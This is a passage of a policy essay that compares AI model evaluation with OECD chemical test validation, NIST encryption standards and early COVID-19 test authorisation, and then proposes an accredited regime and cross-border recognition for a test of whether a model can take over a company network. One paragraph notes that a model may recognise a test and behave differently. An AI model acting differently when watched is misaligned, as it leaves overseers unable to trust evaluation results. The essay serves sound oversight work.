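1. The developer describes the method, including its scientific basis, procedures, quality checks and rule for interpreting data, and shows that it gives consistent results over time.
2. An assessment establishes whether the method is ready for other laboratories to use.
3. Other laboratories try it on reference chemicals, some of them coded so that staff don't know which is which.
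4. Experts review the whole description and the supporting evidence.

A government official called a national coordinator then proposes the guideline to a working party that meets once a year. If the working party accepts the project, an expert group examines the evidence and drafts the text. Countries comment on the draft, and the revised version returns to the working party, which approves guidelines by consensus. The OECD says that its part of the process typically takes 1.5 to 3 years, and that refining and validating a method beforehand can cost several hundred thousand euros.

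The OECD requires that experts be able to examine any formula, algorithm or software a method depends on, and that the public be able to see it once the guideline is published. During validation, only the identity of the chemical in each tube is kept secret. AI evaluators can likewise publish their methods and keep the test items secret.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the system and related work save governments and industry about €309 million a year, after €8 million in costs. Two-thirds of the gross saving comes from about 11 new pesticides a year. Each costs €21.5 million to test and goes on sale in 3.5 regions on average. The OECD assumes that without the system, each additional region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests:

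11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 = €207 million

The 35% comes from a survey of industry, and the OECD considers it conservative. If the true figure were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million, still far more than the system costs.

The system is slow to change. Its guidance on validating methods dates from 2005. *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*, published by NICEATM, an American government centre that evaluates alternatives to animal testing, reports that a revised version is expected to go for approval in 2027. In January 2023 the national coordinators warned that a lack of money for trials outside developers' own laboratories was holding up new methods. Anyone setting up an AI regime should budget for such trials from the start, because a developer has little reason to pay a rival laboratory to find fault with its test.

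Inspection can also make regulators overlook good evidence. In 2009, scientists led by John Peterson Myers argued that regulators had judged bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on a few industry-funded studies because those followed good laboratory practice. They said regulators had given little weight to a much larger body of academic research. A study can follow good laboratory practice and still use an insensitive method. An AI regulator should therefore let results from unaccredited researchers trigger a review, even if it won't accept them as grounds for clearing a model.

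The OECD makes its system less rigid with performance-based guidelines, which specify reference chemicals and the results a method should get on them. If a new method uses the same technology to measure the same thing as an existing guideline and meets its targets, the OECD can add the method to that guideline instead of writing a new one.

### Encryption

NIST used open competition to replace its old encryption standard. The old key was short enough for a purpose-built machine to guess, and the standard's makers had kept some design criteria secret. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to submit a cipher (a method of scrambling data). It accepted 15 candidates and asked everyone, including the rival teams, to try to break them. Cryptographers found a weakness in one, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the list to five in 1999,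 chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

A product can use a sound cipher badly, for instance by choosing predictable keys or leaving them in memory. Since 1995 NIST and its Canadian counterpart have run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that do the encryption. Accredited commercial laboratories test each module and send a report to the programme, whose staff review it and issue a certificate that both governments accept. Thousands of outsiders can attack a published cipher, but few will examine one company's network router, so it makes sense to have an accredited laboratory do it.

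The programme also has a serious backlog. By the early 2020s, vendors often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had finished, because the programme's reviewers couldn't keep up with the reports. NIST responded with more automation and interim certificates that required a lighter review. The delay can make products less safe because a certificate covers a particular version. A vendor that fixes a flaw may have to choose between selling the validated version with the flaw and the fixed version without a certificate. Accrediting more laboratories would have lengthened the queue, and an AI regulator that insisted on approving every report would risk the same problem.

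Accredited testers can miss flaws in a method that has not been published. In 2017 Czech researchers and their colleagues disclosed that a widely used Infineon chip library generated keys that attackers could work out. Laboratories had tested products containing the library, and those products had certificates, but Infineon had never published its method of generating keys. The researchers found the flaw by studying the keys it produced.

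In the other case, the method was public, and open review found a problem six years before NIST acted on it. NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a back door. NIST could have withdrawn the generator then, but it advised against using it only in 2013, after leaked documents pointed to the National Security Agency.

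### COVID-19 tests in early 2020

The first months of the pandemic put both regimes under time pressure. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within days, the World Health Organization published a Berlin laboratory's protocol for detecting the virus by PCR, a technique that copies genetic material until there is enough to measure. Laboratories in many countries started using it before a journal had reviewed it. Yale researchers later compared the main published protocols and found that one of the Berlin protocol's components was much less sensitive than the others, probably because it didn't quite match the virus. Other laboratories could replace that component because they knew exactly what it was.

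American laboratories had the same information but less freedom to use it. On 4 February the government declared an emergency, so even hospital laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their own tests. The FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that day, but many public health laboratories found that one of its components gave false positives. The country had no other authorised test for more than three weeks. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves and apply for authorisation afterwards, within 15 business days.

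Authorisation can be quick. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, using an emergency procedure the country had created after an earlier outbreak.

The FDA then loosened its rules too far. From 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation if they said they had validated the tests and labelled them accordingly. More than a hundred reached the market, and many were inaccurate. In May the FDA required companies to apply for authorisation and set minimum standards. Tests had to detect at least 90% of past infections (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 95% of people who had never been infected (specificity). If 5% of people had been infected, a test that just met these standards would still produce more false positives than true ones, about 48 compared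 with 45 per thousand people tested.

The FDA also had the National Cancer Institute run many of the tests on a common set of blood samples and published the results. Two senior FDA officials wrote in 2021 that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review.

In February the FDA relaxed the rules for laboratories that inspectors had already checked for competence, and in March it extended this to almost anyone selling a product. An emergency route for AI tests should follow the February rule. It will work only if the accreditor has approved enough evaluators before the emergency.

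### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI company can change its model, tools or safeguards overnight, whereas a sealed sample of a chemical will usually be the same substance next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If an AI certificate took a year to issue, as those for cryptographic modules do, it would often describe a model that customers no longer use.

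Unlike a chemical, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so agreement among ten laboratories could mean only that the model recognised the test each time. No division of work between open reviewers and accredited testers solves this problem.

Cryptographers could attack AES without anyone's permission, and virologists needed only the published genome and patient samples. But the strongest AI models belong to a few companies, which decide who gets a version without safeguards. Fewer people can therefore criticise a test by running it, so a combined regime needs both a good protocol and a law that compels access.

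AI evaluators also lack good reference materials. A toxicologist can check a new method on substances whose effects are known, but AI evaluators have no agreed set of models whose ability to take over real networks is known.

### A combined regime for one cyber test

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can take full control of a small company network without active defenders, starting from inside the network and using no more than 100 million tokens. The regulator has the legal power to demand access to the model. The numbers and deadlines below are suggestions, and a pilot would probably change some of them.

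| Step | Who decides | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Public method | A government institute writes the protocol; the regulator sets the threshold | Evaluators score the same transcript differently |
| Held-out networks | An independent custodian keeps them; vetted reviewers can reject any of them | Models do much better on old networks than on new ones |
| Accredited evaluators | The accreditation body admits them; the regulator assigns them | Rechecks of the same model give different scores |
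| Comparison round | An independent organiser sets the limits; the accreditation body acts on the results | A laboratory gives two copies of one model very different scores |
| Published results | The evaluator writes the conclusion; the regulator rules on redactions | Reports omit settings, or redactions keep growing |
| Expiry date | The protocol fixes it; the regulator may extend it once | The best models all score near the top, or no replacement is ready |
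| Emergency route | A standing panel accepts or rejects a provisional test within two working days | A second laboratory can't repeat the finding, or provisional tests never end |

**Public method.** The institute publishes the claim, the rules for building networks, the agent software, the scoring code and a few practice networks. Anyone may object, and the institute must publicly answer each substantial objection within 30 days. The regulator separately announces the consequences of a result, such as restricting a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts to approved customers. This is the regulator's job because how much danger to tolerate is a political choice, and the people who write the test have no special claim to make it.

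**Held-out networks.** The custodian commissions networks that follow the published rules and has people with experience of real intrusions review them. It needs many networks. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 100 attempts, or 10 billion tokens, and makes ten attempts on each of ten networks. If all 100 attempts fail and are independent, the true success rate is probably below 3%. But the model may be able to break into some kinds of network every time and others never. Repeating an attempt then adds nothing, and the evaluator can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model could take over as many as 26% of such networks. Making two attempts on each of 50 networks would lower that limit to about 6% for the same number of tokens. Building 50 networks costs more, so the custodian should create variants of a smaller number of designs and report how different the variants really are.

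The accreditation body assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, watches each one run the test, and grants a flexible scope. The regulator then picks an accredited laboratory at random from those without a conflict of interest and pays it from a fund that developers support. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Random assignment removes much of that pressure. For some assessments, the regulator should have a second laboratory repeat a few attempts, chosen after the first laboratory has reported.

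Laboratories should go through a proficiency test before their results count. The test could follow the OECD's use of coded chemicals. The organiser sends each laboratory several models with downloadable weights, under code names. One model appears twice, and another has had extra training in network attacks. The laboratories use shortened networks to save money. With 100 independent attempts on each copy and a success rate of about 40%, the scores for the two identical copies should differ by less than 14 percentage points about 95% of the time. A laboratory with a much larger gap is testing inconsistently. One that can't tell the specially trained model from the original may be poor at elicitation, provided that the organiser has confirmed the training worked.

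The developer supplies the launch version of the model and one without safeguards, along with a digital fingerprint of each file so that a second laboratory can confirm it has the same model. Within ten working days of finishing, the evaluator publishes a standard form listing the versions, tools, attempts, successes, time allowed and any departures from the protocol. The regulator doesn't approve the report before publication, which avoids the kind of queue that built up in cryptographic validation. If the developer gave less access than the protocol requires, the evaluator may report successful attacks but may not conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested.

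The test result expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model's weights or adds tools that could help it attack. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring for things that change fast. For this test, monitoring could be as simple as automatically notifying the regulator when a fingerprint changes. The protocol lasts a year, or until a model takes control of 80% of the held-out networks. The institute must start on a replacement when a model reaches 50%, because building one will take several months.

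**Emergency route.** If a researcher finds a new way of organising agents that triples their success rate, any accredited evaluator may try it immediately in a sealed environment and must notify the standing panel. If the panel accepts the method as a provisional test, a second laboratory has 30 days to repeat the finding, and the provisional test ends after 90 days unless the institute adds it to the protocol. A successful attack counts immediately, but no one may use a provisional test to clear a model. This restriction prevents a repeat of the problem with antibody tests, when weak products falsely reassured people during an emergency.

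The regime is elaborate for a single test. A small country couldn't staff it, and even a large one should use the same custodian, organiser and accreditation body for several tests. The regime also doesn't prove that test results are linked to real attacks, so the institute should compare the results once a year with what criminals have done using the same models. If models that failed the test are repeatedly used in successful intrusions of the kind it covers, the test is measuring the wrong thing, even if the laboratories' results agree closely.

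Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. He is probably right about developers' attitudes, but their enthusiasm matters less in a regime like this one, where they don't choose the evaluator, the networks or the wording of the report.

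### Accepting results across borders

If several governments each demanded their own version of this test, a handful of evaluators would spend their time repeating work, and more people would work with models that have no safeguards. Governments have begun to ask for common tests but haven't yet agreed to accept each other's results.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Jefferson Public Radio later reported, citing Finland's foreign ministry, that nearly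 30 countries had supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. The broadcaster doesn't name the statement, but it is probably this one, which stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The statement also does not specify who counts as a qualified evaluator or how much access is sufficient. An accreditation scheme could define who is qualified, and a published protocol could set out much of what counts as sufficient access.

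Britain and France did sign a more detailed text seven weeks later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. They also committed to a common evaluation framework with shared technical standards, and recognised that the International Network, which published guidance on automated tests in July, can help make results comparable.

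The developers' commitment is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read this as permission to carry on as before. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

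Unlike the OECD's 1981 decision, neither text obliges one country to accept another's test data. Part of the system needed for this already exists. Most national accreditation bodies belong to an international arrangement under which they recognise each other's accreditations, so a British accreditation for the network test could be recognised in Canada. But that arrangement covers the laboratory's competence and doesn't supply a common protocol or bind regulators.

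Countries could start with a single test. Each would accept another's result if the evaluator used the agreed version of the protocol, held an accreditation the others recognised, had passed the comparison round and had published the model's fingerprint. Each would keep its own threshold, so Norway could restrict a model that succeeded in 10% of attempts while Canada waited for 20%. A country could still order its own test if it had a specific reason to doubt the result. Governments would also be wise to keep some duplicate testing, especially by different methods, because a flaw in a single shared protocol could mislead all of them at once.

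Secret test items make this harder than it is for chemicals. If every country's evaluators received the same held-out networks, a leak in one country would spoil the test for all of them. Each country could instead build its own set to the published rules and use the coded models to check that the sets were about equally difficult. Governments may also be reluctant to rely on foreign evaluators for the most sensitive tests. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, but since 2014 they have mostly limited recognition to the lower levels of assurance.

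The largest obstacle is that most leading developers are American. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to convince the largest AI companies to follow guidelines like those in the joint statement. Their influence would be greater if each refused to buy a model without an accepted result. California can't sign a treaty on its own, but its agencies have yet to write the criteria for designating evaluators and could choose ones that other governments would recognise.
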